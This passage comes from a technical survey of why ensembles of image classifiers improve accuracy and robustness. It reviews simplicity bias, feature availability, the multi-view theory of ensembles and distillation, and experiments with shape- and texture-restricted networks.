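In the appendix, Shah and colleagues write that the gains from ensembles in practice "may stem" from combining simple, noisy features. In the conclusion, they drop the "may" and write that their results "suggest" the gains do stem from this. Both statements rest on the same evidence, which supports only the weaker wording.

Their description of colour and texture involves several simple features, noise in each of them, and a more complex feature that the ensemble ignores. Neither dataset in the ensemble experiment has all three. MS-5 has several equally simple features, but no noise and no complex feature to ignore. Noisy LMS-7 has noise and complex features, but only one simple feature, so the ensemble members have nothing to combine. The suggestion therefore draws on part of each result. A direct test would have needed, say, five noisy linear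 blocks alongside a few clean 7-slabs.

An ensemble could become more robust by combining simple features. Suppose three members use colour, texture and background respectively, and each cue is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right about 78% of the time without any use of shape. But a single network can also reduce its errors by combining noisy cues, because texture can correct some of the examples on which colour fails. In a related experiment, Shah and colleagues trained wide networks to withstand small adversarial changes, on data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. Each network relied on several of the simpler 5-slabs at once and still ignored every 7-slab. If one network already pools the simple cues, an ensemble gains less by pooling them again.

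On MS-5, the members' errors were nearly independent, and combining ten members cut the error rate from about 25% to 5%. On noisy LMS-7, the members made the same errors, and combining ten did not change the error rate. Ordinary image classifiers fell in between, where combining ten members of the deep ensembles trained on ImageNet removed about a sixth of the errors. Members that combine a few simple features would produce this intermediate result, but so would members that all use the same mixture of simple and complex features and apply it slightly differently.

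Shah and colleagues also did not test an ensemble on images, even MNIST-CIFAR. The ensemble members were small networks, and the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples. The suggestion was originally about ordinary accuracy, and the experiment does not show whether it holds for shifted data, where researchers most want an explanation.

Morwani and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2020 paper, came somewhat closer to natural images. They froze a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained small networks with one hidden layer on its 2,048 output features. On Waterbirds, almost every answer depended on three directions in the space of those features. Accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5% when they replaced everything outside those directions with values from another image, but replacing the three directions themselves lowered it to 62.5%, on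 a dataset where one class is much more common than the other. A new network trained without those directions still did well, so the first network had not used all the useful information.

They also compared two small networks trained independently on the same frozen features. The less accurate network also made about 97% of the more accurate one's mistakes on Waterbirds, and about 93% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When the second network could not use the directions that the first had relied on, the shares fell to about 85% and 89%. So independent training produced very little variety in this setting. However, these networks all used the same frozen features, whereas each member of a vanilla ensemble learns its own from scratch. Directions in feature space also have no labels, so the three directions might encode the colour of the water or the shape of a beak.

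### Easy to extract, or simple?

The number of linear pieces explains which feature a network uses on the synthetic data, but it can't be the only thing that affects the choice. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input), which earlier studies had often mixed together. They built data from two features, gave each its own predictivity, and made one more available by multiplying its signal before adding the two together. A single straight cut was enough to use either feature, so the two were equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition.

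When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If that feature's signal was strong enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with network depth. Linear models showed little of it, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation produced it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for which feature should dominate. Write a for a feature's availability and μ for the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between them, in units of the spread within a class. Predictivity rises with μ: a feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 75% of the time has μ = 0.67. In a wide two-layer network, the prediction is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

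a · μ

So a shortcut that is right 75% of the time outweighs a stable feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's signal is about 1.9 times as strong. Below that ratio, the stable feature counts for more. The derivation uses several approximations, and it shows only which feature has more influence, so the network may still use the other one.

In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and a ResNet-18 favoured the larger object even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. On the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds in misleading surroundings. A network may therefore rely on a lake more than a bird's outline partly because the lake fills more of the image,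 regardless of how many linear pieces either feature needs.

Ensemble members with the same architecture and data have the same differences in feature availability, which should push them towards the same feature. But changing the pictures can change which feature they rely on, so "ensembles ignore shape" could be true of one dataset and false of another.

### When complex features pay

The compression account of Marty and colleagues also takes into account the amount of data. In their formula, a complex feature is favored once the bits it saves on the examples exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. They estimated how many bits it takes to describe a rule from how slowly a network learns it, so a rule counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. To measure learning speed, they trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added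 up the excess error on new examples along the way.

They used these costs to predict the dataset size at which a network should switch from one feature to another. Across their configurations of coloured and watermarked digits, the predicted sizes had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched. Networks switched to shape at a smaller dataset size when the colour shortcut was noisier, and adding more watermark patterns to memorise delayed the switch to the watermark. The account assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, so it predicts an abrupt switch, but the trained networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point.

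This account also helps interpret the 2020 experiments. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit predicts the label perfectly, so using the photograph saves no bits however many examples there are, and a network should never switch to it. In noisy LMS-7 with p = 0.1, the linear feature requires one extra bit for each example in the noisy strip, or 0.1 bits per example on average. Over 40,000 examples, the 7-slab feature would therefore save about 4,000 bits. The networks didn't switch, which is what the account predicts if learning the 7-slab feature takes more bits than that. If so, they should switch with enough additional data, whereas an absolute preference for simple features would persist however much data there was. We can't tell which is right from the published figures, because Shah and colleagues did not vary the amount of data in that experiment.

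The choice of labels can have the same effect as more data. In the joined pictures of *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the digit on top (the simple half) only narrows the label to a group of classes, and the photograph (the complex half) determines the class within that group. Networks trained on these pictures used the photographs, with an average accuracy of 93.65% within the groups, but networks largely ignored the photographs when the digit alone determined the label.

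Colour alone distinguishes swans from bears with few errors, so a network has little to gain from learning complex features for that task. It has more to gain on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many dog breeds that share a coat colour and a typical background. How much more is uncertain, since even a network restricted to tiny image patches did fairly well on ImageNet.

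## December 2020: The theory that each network learns a different view

A network may need only colour to tell swans from bears, but it can recognise a class such as "car" by several features that are about equally easy to learn. Six months after the experiments of Shah and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) based a theory of ensembles on this possibility in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They wanted to explain why ten networks that all fit the training images perfectly, and do about equally well on new ones, can together be several points more accurate than any one of them. They also wanted to explain distillation, in which a single network trains on the ensemble's outputs as well as the true labels. This network often does better than one trained on the labels alone, which means a single network is capable of higher accuracy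 than ordinary training achieves.

According to the theory, most images contain several features, called views, each of which is enough to recognise the class. For example, a car seen from the side shows its wheels, windows and headlights. A car seen head-on may show no wheels, so a network that recognises cars by their wheels will miss it, but one that relies on headlights will still recognise it.

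### The four-feature example

Suppose views v₁ and v₂ indicate class 1, and views v₃ and v₄ indicate class 2. Among the images of class 1, 80% show both v₁ and v₂, 10% show only v₁, and 10% show only v₂. The same proportions apply to class 2 with v₃ and v₄. Each image also contains one view from the other class at a tenth of full strength, because a car's headlight, for example, can look slightly like a cat's eye.

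Early in training, a network learns one view for each class, say v₁ and v₃, and its random starting weights determine which. It now correctly classifies the 80% of training images that show both views and the 10% that show only the view it has learned. These images, 90% of the total, then almost stop influencing the weights. With the standard loss, an image raises the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives that class. At p = 0.99, this effect is a fiftieth as large as at p = 0.5.

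The remaining 10% of images show only the view the network has not learned. In principle it could learn the view from them, but in the theory there are too few, so the network memorises them by their random noise instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%, while accuracy on new images stays at 90%. Similarly, networks in the noisy experiments of Shah and colleagues memorised difficult examples even though a usable feature was available.

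A network with another seed has an even chance of learning v₂ instead of v₁. Suppose that an ensemble gets an image right whenever at least one member has learned a view that the image shows. It then gets every image with two views right. For an image with one view, the chance that all L members have missed that view is 1/2^L, and such images make up 20% of the total. The expected accuracy is therefore

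1 − 0.2 × (1/2)^L = 1 − 0.1 × 2^(1 − L)

which is 90% for one network, 95% for two and 99.4% for five. This is a simplified illustration, and it ignores the weak features of the other class.

The result also depends on averaging scores rather than counting votes. Suppose an image shows only v₁, and four of ten members have learned v₁. The other six can respond only to the trace of the other class, so all six may choose the wrong class, and a majority vote would then fail. With averaging, the correct class scores about 0.4, because the four members give it about 1 and the six give it about 0. The wrong class averages at most 0.1, even if all ten members respond to its trace. Averaging works because members that recognise a view give much higher scores than members that don't.

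### The theorem and its assumptions

The formal version has a large number of classes, k, with two views per class. An image consists of k² patches. Each view is a direction in the space of patch values, at right angles to every other view, and appears in a few patches. The other patches contain noise and faint traces of views. A share μ of the images is single-view, meaning that one of the two views for the correct class is much weaker than the other. The network has one trained layer of convolutional filters and learns by gradient descent from random starting weights.

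Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with high probability, one such network classifies every training image correctly but gets between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new images wrong. The average of several networks gets at most 0.01μ wrong, or 0.001μ in the formal statement. The number of networks needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of k. The single network's error is about half of μ because it has learned only one view for nearly every class, and half of the single-view images mainly show the other view.

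Each network learns only one view partly because of its activation function, a smoothed version of ReLU. For small inputs z, the function is proportional to z⁴, so its slope is proportional to z³. If the starting weights respond 20% more strongly to headlights than to wheels, the response to headlights grows about 1.7 times as fast (1.2³). The gap widens until the network can classify most cars by headlights alone, and the gradient shrinks. Even if one view is consistently stronger than the other, the starting weights can still make a network learn the weaker one first.

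The memorisation step needs more specific conditions. In the main version of the theorem, the training set has about k^1.2 single-view images, or k^0.2 per class. With 100 classes that is two or three images each, which a network can easily memorise. But in the four-feature example, a tenth of the training set is left over. The compression arithmetic of Marty and colleagues suggests that if the training set is large, learning the second view should eventually compress the data better than memorising thousands of images. Allen-Zhu and Li state that the theorem also holds for other sizes of training set, but their explanation is that the network memorises because too few images are left to teach it the second view.

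### Ten networks, averaged or trained as one

Allen-Zhu and Li trained standard image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy for an ordinary 34-layer network and for a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width. The "sum" is a single large model made by adding several networks together and training them jointly from the start. For the wide network, the sum includes only four networks because of memory limits.

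| | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network (mean of ten) | 71.66% | 81.51% |
| Average of ten networks | 76.85% | 84.69% |
| Sum trained jointly | 68.88% | 81.83% |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | 73.74% | 83.81% |
| One network distilled from another single network | 73.14% | 83.56% |

Size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. The jointly trained sum is equally large, but it did worse than one network for ResNet-34 and gained at most half a point for the wide networks. The theory can explain this, because the sum trains as one big network. Once any part of it recognises cars by their headlights, the other parts get little training signal to learn the wheels.

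The pattern was different for kernel models, whose features stay fixed at random values while training only adjusts the weight each one gets. On CIFAR-100, one such model reached 31.90% accuracy, an average of ten reached 38.32%, and a jointly trained sum reached 41.47%. Distilling the ensemble into one model gave 31.38%, so distillation didn't help. The ensemble probably gains from having more random features, which a single kernel model cannot acquire. Ordinary networks can learn new features, so Allen-Zhu and Li think a theory of ensembles has to describe how networks learn them.

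Ensembling helps much less in practice than in the theorem. Averaging ten ResNet-34s cut the error rate from 28.3% to 23.2%, removing 18% of the errors, whereas ten networks would remove nearly all of them in the four-feature example. So even if the theory is right, views that some networks learn and others miss would account for only about a fifth of a single ResNet-34's errors.

### Data without views, and channels as views

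Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for data on which averaging would fail. They drew inputs from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions or mixtures of them, and used small networks to assign the labels. These inputs have no separate parts like headlights and wheels. Across many combinations of data and architecture, the ensemble rarely did better than a single network. In one case, the ensemble scored 91.7% and the single network scored 92.1%.

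This comparison was stricter than the one on CIFAR-100 because it measured the ensemble against the best of the ten networks, not their mean. Accuracy on these data varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point, and the best of ten results is usually about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The comparison could therefore have missed a gain of about one point over the mean, but not a gain of five points. So the contrast with CIFAR-100 is real, and it suggests that the benefit of averaging depends on the structure of the data.

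To look for views in real images, they froze the lower layers of a trained network and fed their output to eight new networks. This output comes in channels, each responding to a different pattern. One version, ResNet-28-4 (b), had 128 channels. When every new network received all of them, a single network scored 78.53% and the ensemble, which averaged the outputs of all eight, scored 81.84%. When each new network received a different eighth of the channels, a single network's score dropped to 74.93%, but the ensemble's dropped only to 81.74%.

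Allen-Zhu and Li regard this as strong evidence that images have multiple views and that an ensemble collects them. It is good evidence that different channels contain overlapping information and that averaging can pool it. But it doesn't show that different seeds lead to different views, because the researchers chose which channels each member received, and the eight members together still had all 128. In a companion test, they merged each group of eight channels into one and gave all eight networks the same reduced input. A single network scored 75.17%, about the same as before, but the ensemble fell to 79.14%. So averaging made up for the missing information only when the members received different channels.

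The paper's evidence on the effect of random seeds is a set of heatmaps in which ten ResNet-34s respond to different parts of the same car. The heatmaps fit the theory, but they cover only a few images and don't measure how often the networks rely on different parts.

### How one network can learn from ten

In distillation, the ensemble's output for a photograph might be "90% cat, 10% car" when the true label is just "cat". In the theory, the extra 10% can teach a network a view it would otherwise miss. For example, a network that has learned v₃ but not v₄ gives class 2 a score of zero on an image of class 1 with a trace of v₄. Some members of the ensemble recognise v₄, so the ensemble scores class 2 and class 1 in a ratio of 0.1 to 2. To match the ensemble, the network has to start responding to v₄, even though it already classifies the image correctly. In the theorem, the distilled network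 learns every view and its error falls to the same level as the ensemble's.

Distillation gave real networks only part of the ensemble's gain, 40% for ResNet-34 and 72% for the wide network. Allen-Zhu and Li also distilled the ensemble into ten separate networks and averaged those. If each had learned every view, averaging them should have added nothing. The distilled ResNet-34s scored 73.57% on average and 75.60% as an ensemble, a gain of two points, compared with five for the original networks. This fits a weaker version of the theory, in which distillation makes the networks more alike but leaves each one missing some views.

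The benefit may also depend on the dataset. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) distilled ensembles of two networks into single networks. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100 but did not rise on ImageNet (76.0% before, 75.8% after). Distillation did make the networks more consistent on ImageNet, where two distilled networks disagreed on 12.9% of images and two ordinary ones on 15.2%. By contrast, averaging two networks does raise accuracy on ImageNet, as the deep-ensemble results of 2017 showed.

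Self-distillation is a sharper test of the theory, because the teacher is a single network of the same kind as the student. According to the theory, the student combines the teacher's views with those it would learn from its own random seed. If the two views of each class are equally likely, these will differ for about half of the classes. Together they cover three quarters of all views, so the error falls from about 0.5μ to 0.25μ, and the theorem guarantees at most 0.26μ. Repeating the process with a new student should add more views and halve the error again each time.

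*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) includes a test of three rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10. In one set of runs, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80% in the first round, then fell to 95.58% in the second and reached 95.62% in the third. Pham, Cho and colleagues conclude that the multi-view hypothesis may not be enough to explain self-distillation. Allen-Zhu and Li had themselves noted that repeated rounds added very little accuracy. But with stronger data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), the same network improved in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. These gains are tiny, and each figure is the mean of only three runs. The experiment is therefore evidence against the error halving repeatedly, but it can't rule out that students learn a few new views.

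Pham and colleagues also distilled ensembles of two to nine networks. Larger ensembles produced better students, as the theory predicts, but every ensemble outperformed its student.

Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads the student to a flatter region of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On CIFAR-10, the student's region was flatter than the teacher's after one round, and further rounds did not make it any flatter, which matches the accuracy figures better. But on a dataset of house numbers, accuracy rose from 95.23% to 95.94% in the first round even though the student's region was slightly steeper by both of their measures. Flatness therefore doesn't explain every gain either, and it doesn't explain why averaging separate networks helps, since an ensemble has no single position in the landscape.

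### Does averaging just reduce variance?

Allen-Zhu and Li reject the older explanation that ensembles work by reducing variance. They point out that every network fits the training data perfectly, so none failed to train. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points across seeds, far less than the ensemble gains. On the Gaussian-like data, accuracy varied more between seeds, but averaging did not help.

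But averaging reduces the variation in predictions for each image, which can be large even when overall accuracy barely varies. If each network had an independent 50% chance of classifying each of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images correctly, the standard deviation of accuracy across networks would be only half a percentage point.

On CIFAR-100, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the same pattern that D'Amour and colleagues had found on ImageNet. Ten runs of a ResNet-56 had a mean accuracy of 73.3% with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but two runs disagreed on 26.8% of the test images. They would have disagreed on about 46% if their errors had been independent. This disagreement leaves plenty of variation for an ensemble to average out.

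The multi-view theory is itself a theory about variance in this sense. In the four-feature example, each network is wrong on about half of the single-view images, but averaging the scores over all possible seeds gives the right answer on every image. There is no bias, and all the error on new images comes from differences between seeds. The small spread in accuracy rules out only the narrower explanation that some networks turn out badly and the others compensate for them.

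Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, measured bias and variance directly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the log loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. With this loss, unlike squared error, averaging probabilities can change the bias. Averaging lowered both bias and variance, but variance fell by much more. They also averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which does not change the bias. The variance fell by a similar amount, but the total loss fell less. Most of the improvement in log loss therefore came from lower variance.

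This doesn't settle the question for accuracy. An average of ten random guessers has a lower loss than one random guesser, but it is no more accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li found that averaging reduced the variance on their Gaussian-like data without improving accuracy. Less variation helps on an image only if the average prediction is right. Under the multi-view theory, it often would be, because the members that recognise a view outweigh the rest.

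It is less certain that the starting weights decide which view a network learns. They are the only source of randomness in the theorem's training process, so two networks that start alike should end alike. But when Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained real networks on CIFAR-10, two runs with the same starting weights and a different data order disagreed on 5.7% of images, compared with 8.0% for two ordinary runs. With the data order fixed as well, runs on a graphics processor still disagreed on 3.7% because of tiny differences in rounding. Since rounding can produce almost half of the usual disagreement, some of that disagreement may have nothing to do with views, although a small disturbance early in training might also switch a network from one view to another.

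### Views compared with simple features

In both theories, the random seed determines which features a network learns when several are about equally easy to learn. Shah and colleagues had observed this in networks trained on data with several equally complex slabs. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it can happen, and in their data, unlike the slab data, each view is missing from some images. A view is therefore a noisy feature, much as Shah and colleagues suppose colour and texture to be, and an ensemble gains by combining several views.

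However, the multi-view theory does not require a view to be simple. A wheel or a headlight has a distinctive shape, so a network may need more than colour or texture to recognise one. If members do learn different views, then they use different features, but those features need not all be simple.

Neither theory shows that an ensemble can recover a harder feature that none of its members has learned. Suppose the overall outline of a car takes much longer to learn than its wheels or headlights. Every network would then classify nearly all the training cars correctly before it had learned the outline, and the training signal for learning it would fade. Training with more seeds would produce more networks that recognise wheels or headlights, but none that recognise the outline. Allen-Zhu and Li describe their features as "symmetric", and their proof allows only moderate differences in strength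 between the views of a class, so it does not cover a class with one easy view and one much harder one.

The theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy, since its training and test images come from the same source, but the arithmetic extends to some kinds of shifted data. If fog hid one view in half of the images instead of a fifth, the same simplified formula would give an accuracy of 75% for one network and 98.4% for an ensemble of five. An ensemble should therefore lose less accuracy than a single network when a shift removes views. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, however, the lawn is a view of the wrong class at full strength. The theorem assumes that views of other classes appear only at reduced strength, so it gives no reason to expect averaging to help with that photograph.

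### Do real images have this structure?

Researchers still use the example to reason about other problems. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses it to compare ordinary training with training on adversarially altered images, but changes the proportions so that 60% of images have both views, 20% have only the first, and 20% have only the second. A network that had learned one view per class would then be right on 80% of images.

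*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) introduces a method for estimating which views a network uses to classify an image, and applies it to networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that based their predictions on more views tended to be more accurate. This supports the idea that real images contain several sufficient features, but it also suggests that a single network can use more than one of them for the same image. The two-view example doesn't allow for that, though Allen-Zhu and Li mention a version with more features per class, in which each network learns a subset. An ensemble would gain less in that case, because each member would miss fewer features that the others could supply.

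The most direct challenge comes from Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and extracted 50 features from each, defining a feature as one of the main directions in which the activations of the last hidden layer vary. They then grouped features from different networks that responded to the same images. This gave 680 groups, where 50 would mean that all the networks had learned the same features and 1,000 would mean that they shared none. The number depends on how similar two features must be to count as one, but pairs of networks with more features in common also tended to make more of the same mistakes. This is evidence that members use partly different features and that the differences affect their errors. Some of the differences may come from the training data rather than the random seeds, because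 each network trained on its own random selection of 45,000 images.

Jiang and colleagues then counted how many features each image contained. The ensemble was most confident about images with few features, and images with many features often showed unusual examples or odd viewpoints. This is the opposite of the multi-view theory, in which images that show all the views of their class are the easiest because every network recognises them. Some features were also far more common than others, and more networks learned the common ones, so the views were not equally likely to be learned.

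This result weakens the theory's account of real data, but it may contradict that account less directly than it seems to. The count includes every feature that an image activates, even those that indicate other classes, so an image that looks partly like a cat and partly like a car could have a high count without showing many views of its own class. Also, a direction in the activations is a statistical summary and need not correspond to a visible feature such as a wheel.

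In place of equal views, Jiang and colleagues propose that typical images contain a few common features and unusual images contain many rare ones. A network learns a limited number of features, and it learns common ones more often. It classifies an image correctly if the two share at least one feature, and otherwise guesses. In the settings they use for their simulations, each class has 20 common and 180 rare features, of which a network learns 7 and 3. A typical image contains 5 of the common features, so the chance that it shares none with the network is

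C(13, 5) / C(20, 5) ≈ 0.08

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. An unusual image contains 10 of the rare features, and the same calculation gives a chance of 0.84. If one member with a matching feature were enough, ten networks would recognise nearly all the typical images and about 82% of the unusual ones (1 − 0.84¹⁰), compared with 16% for a single network. On this model, most of the gain from averaging would come from unusual images, where each network has learned only a few of the many rare features that could identify them.

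## 2020–2023: Tests on natural images and against larger single networks

Some researchers built networks that had to use different features and studied how they behaved on photographs. Their results give a standard for judging how much networks trained from different seeds differ. Others asked whether one larger network could do what an ensemble does.

### Networks that see only edges or small patches

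Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, restricted the information each network could use. For shape, they first ran an edge detector over every picture. The Canny detector removes colour and leaves a black-and-white drawing of the edges, such as a cow's outline. The Sobel detector also removes colour, but its edges vary in strength, so some texture remains. For texture, they used a BagNet, a network that examines small patches, such as a piece of a cow's dotted fur, and pools the results without regard to where each patch was. The patches measured 20 × 20 pixels in pictures of 96 × 96, and 10 × 10 in pictures of 32 × 32.

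Neither restriction isolates a single cue. Burgert and colleagues point out that the "texture" in cue-conflict images also contains colour and pieces of contour, and so does a 20-pixel patch. The contrast is therefore between edges without colour and local detail with colour.

The networks in the table were trained on only 100 pictures per class, from CIFAR-10 and from STL-10, which also has ten classes but larger pictures. "Standard" networks saw the whole picture. Paired networks of the same kind differ only in seed. The correlation is between whether one network got each test picture right and whether the other did, and it equals error consistency when the two are equally accurate. Jain and colleagues combined each pair in three ways and reported the best result, which nearly always came from the plain average.

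| Pair | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-10 members | CIFAR-10 ensemble | STL-10 correlation | STL-10 members | STL-10 ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard + standard | 0.60 | 52.5%, 51.8% | 54.0% | 0.55 | 53.7%, 55.4% | 57.1% |
| Sobel + Sobel | 0.59 | 51.9%, 53.7% | 54.7% | 0.65 | 55.5%, 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Canny + Canny | 0.55 | 45.5%, 44.2% | 46.7% | 0.52 | 56.3%, 55.0% | 58.2% |
| BagNet + BagNet | 0.66 | 42.2%, 42.6% | 43.5% | 0.49 | 52.0%, 50.3% | 53.4% |
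| Standard + Sobel | 0.26 | 52.5%, 51.9% | 58.2% | 0.39 | 53.7%, 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Standard + BagNet | 0.38 | 52.5%, 42.2% | 53.0% | 0.36 | 53.7%, 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Sobel + BagNet | 0.17 | 51.9%, 42.2% | 55.1% | 0.26 | 55.5%, 52.0% | 59.8% |
| Canny + BagNet | 0.14 | 45.5%, 42.2% | 50.6% | 0.21 | 56.3%, 52.0% | 61.4% |

Networks of the same kind made many of the same mistakes, while an edge network (Canny) and a BagNet shared far fewer. On STL-10, combining two standard networks raised accuracy 2.5 points above their mean, and combining the Canny network with the BagNet raised it 7.3 points. The margin of error on each accuracy is a little under one point, so the difference is real.

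But a large gain doesn't guarantee a good ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the best pair was standard with Sobel, because the BagNet was too weak. With more data, the restrictions reduced accuracy even more. Jain and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 96 × 96 pixels. Combining two standard networks raised accuracy from about 60.3% each to 63.4%, the best result of any pair. Sobel with BagNet gained 7 points but started from about 52%, so it reached only 59.4%. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, standard with BagNet scored 93.0% and two standard networks scored 92.8%, a difference too small to show which pair is better.

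### What two seeds of a standard network share

These results show no sign that different seeds divide standard networks into those that rely on shape and those that rely on texture. A standard network can use outlines, textures or both, so if some seeds led to outlines and others to textures, two standard networks should have a lower correlation than two BagNets, which are limited to textures. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.65 for two standard networks, 0.65 for two BagNets and 0.64 for two Sobel networks, compared with 0.45 for a Sobel network and a BagNet. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, all the same-kind pairs had correlations between 0.58 and 0.60. Each figure comes from a single pair, so small differences mean little.

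That fits the suggestion of Shah and colleagues, but it also fits the alternative that all members share one mixture of cues.

The gains from averaging are harder to reconcile with this suggestion. On ImageNet, averaging two networks added 3.0 points for standard networks, 2.9 for BagNets and 3.2 for Sobel networks. The Sobel networks' inputs contained no colour and little fine texture, yet averaging helped them as much as the others, so a gain of this size doesn't require pooling colour with texture. This doesn't refute the broader idea that ensembles pool simple features, because the edges themselves may contain several simple cues.

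### When only some members rely on a shortcut

Jain and colleagues also gave each class in STL-10 its own colour tint, but only in the labelled training pictures. The tint predicted the class perfectly in training but was absent from the test. Before testing each network, they trained it further on its own predictions for unlabelled, untinted pictures. The Canny network, which could hardly detect the tint, scored 57.3%. The standard network scored 17.6% and the BagNet 13.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

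Combining the Canny network with the BagNet gave 48.3%, nine points worse than the Canny network alone, even though the two used different features and one of them used a stable feature. Averaging predictions does not identify which member is more reliable. In a similar test on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was a shortcut for gender, the Canny network scored 85.7% alone and 84.1% with a BagNet.

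Jain and colleagues got better results with co-training, in which each of the two networks labels the unlabelled pictures it is most confident about, and both then train on the pooled labels. The BagNet's accuracy on the tinted task rose from 13.5% to 55.3%. This worked because the shortcut was missing from the unlabelled pictures. On the celebrity photographs, a co-trained BagNet reached 91.4% when hair colour and gender were unrelated in the unlabelled pictures, but only 76.5% when the shortcut held there too.

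The advantage of co-training different kinds of network also shrank as the number of labels grew. With 1,000 labelled STL-10 pictures and no tint, a new network trained on labels from Canny and BagNet scored 67.3%, and one trained on labels from two standard networks scored 61.2%. With 4,000, the scores were 77.4% and 78.9%.

### One network can combine shape and texture

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, used labels to control how much networks relied on shape and texture, instead of restricting their input. They repainted training pictures with the texture of other training pictures, producing, for example, a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. They trained one network to label this picture a chimpanzee, which made it favour shape, and another to label it a lemon, which made it favour texture. They trained a third with a split label of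 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. All three networks also trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

The first two networks were good at different classes. The shape network did well on obelisks but badly on fur coats. The texture network did well on brain coral but badly on trolleybuses, whose texture can vary with the advertisements on their sides. The table compares the ensemble of these two networks with the single network trained on split labels and with an ordinary network. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

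| Test | Ordinary network | Shape + texture ensemble | One network, split labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.4% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy on photographs chosen because other classifiers failed on them | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Error score on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures (lower is better) | 75.0 | 68.6 | 67.5 |
| Accuracy on pictures with the texture replaced | 7.4% | 16.3% | 17.4% |
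| Accuracy after small adversarial changes | 17.1% | 20.4% | 27.4% |

The ensemble was more robust than the ordinary network on three of the four harder tests, but training its members on repainted pictures may have helped more than averaging them did. Li and colleagues didn't report results for an ensemble of two ordinary networks, which would have shown how much the difference between shape and texture contributed. The single network with split labels was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on ImageNet but more robust on all four harder tests. A single network can therefore combine shape and texture if it is trained to use both.

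### How much the training has to differ

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models with one ordinary ResNet-50. The differences between these models were less extreme and artificial than those created by forcing networks to use edges or patches. Some models differed from the ResNet-50 only in random seed, while others had different training settings, such as the learning rate, or a different architecture, training objective or training dataset. Most comparisons used only models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that none was much more accurate than the others.

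They measured the share of pictures that exactly one of the two models got right. This share was smallest for models that differed only in seed, rose in the order just given, and was largest for models that differed in both objective and dataset. The gain from averaging rose with this share. The ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) and ALIGN (75.5%), a model trained to match pictures with text, reached 83.4% together.

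ALIGN was also trained on far more pictures, so some of the seven-point gain may come from information that ImageNet doesn't contain, rather than from learning different features from ImageNet. CLIP, another model trained on pictures and text, did better than the ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the datasets caused this difference.

When only one of two models is right, their average follows the more confident one. When a ResNet-50 was paired with CLIP, the model that was right tended to be much more confident. Neither model was noticeably more confident when the pair was two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds. The result for seeds is more useful here because it counts against a strict version of the multi-view theory. Under that theory, a member that had learned the headlights visible in a picture should be much more confident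 than one that had learned only wheels.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also pooled the final-layer features of two models, ranked them by how varied they were, and measured how many a linear classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet. The average was 2,304 for models trained with different seeds, 2,057 for different training settings, 1,392 for different architectures and 512 for different datasets. A single ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, so models trained with different seeds seem to have heavily overlapping features. The figure for different datasets is harder to interpret, because a model trained on more data may have better features as well as different ones.

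### Do ensembles have effective robustness?

These comparisons show how ensemble members differ, but not whether the differences make an ensemble robust. Testing for robustness requires a fair baseline, because more accurate networks usually do better on shifted images too.

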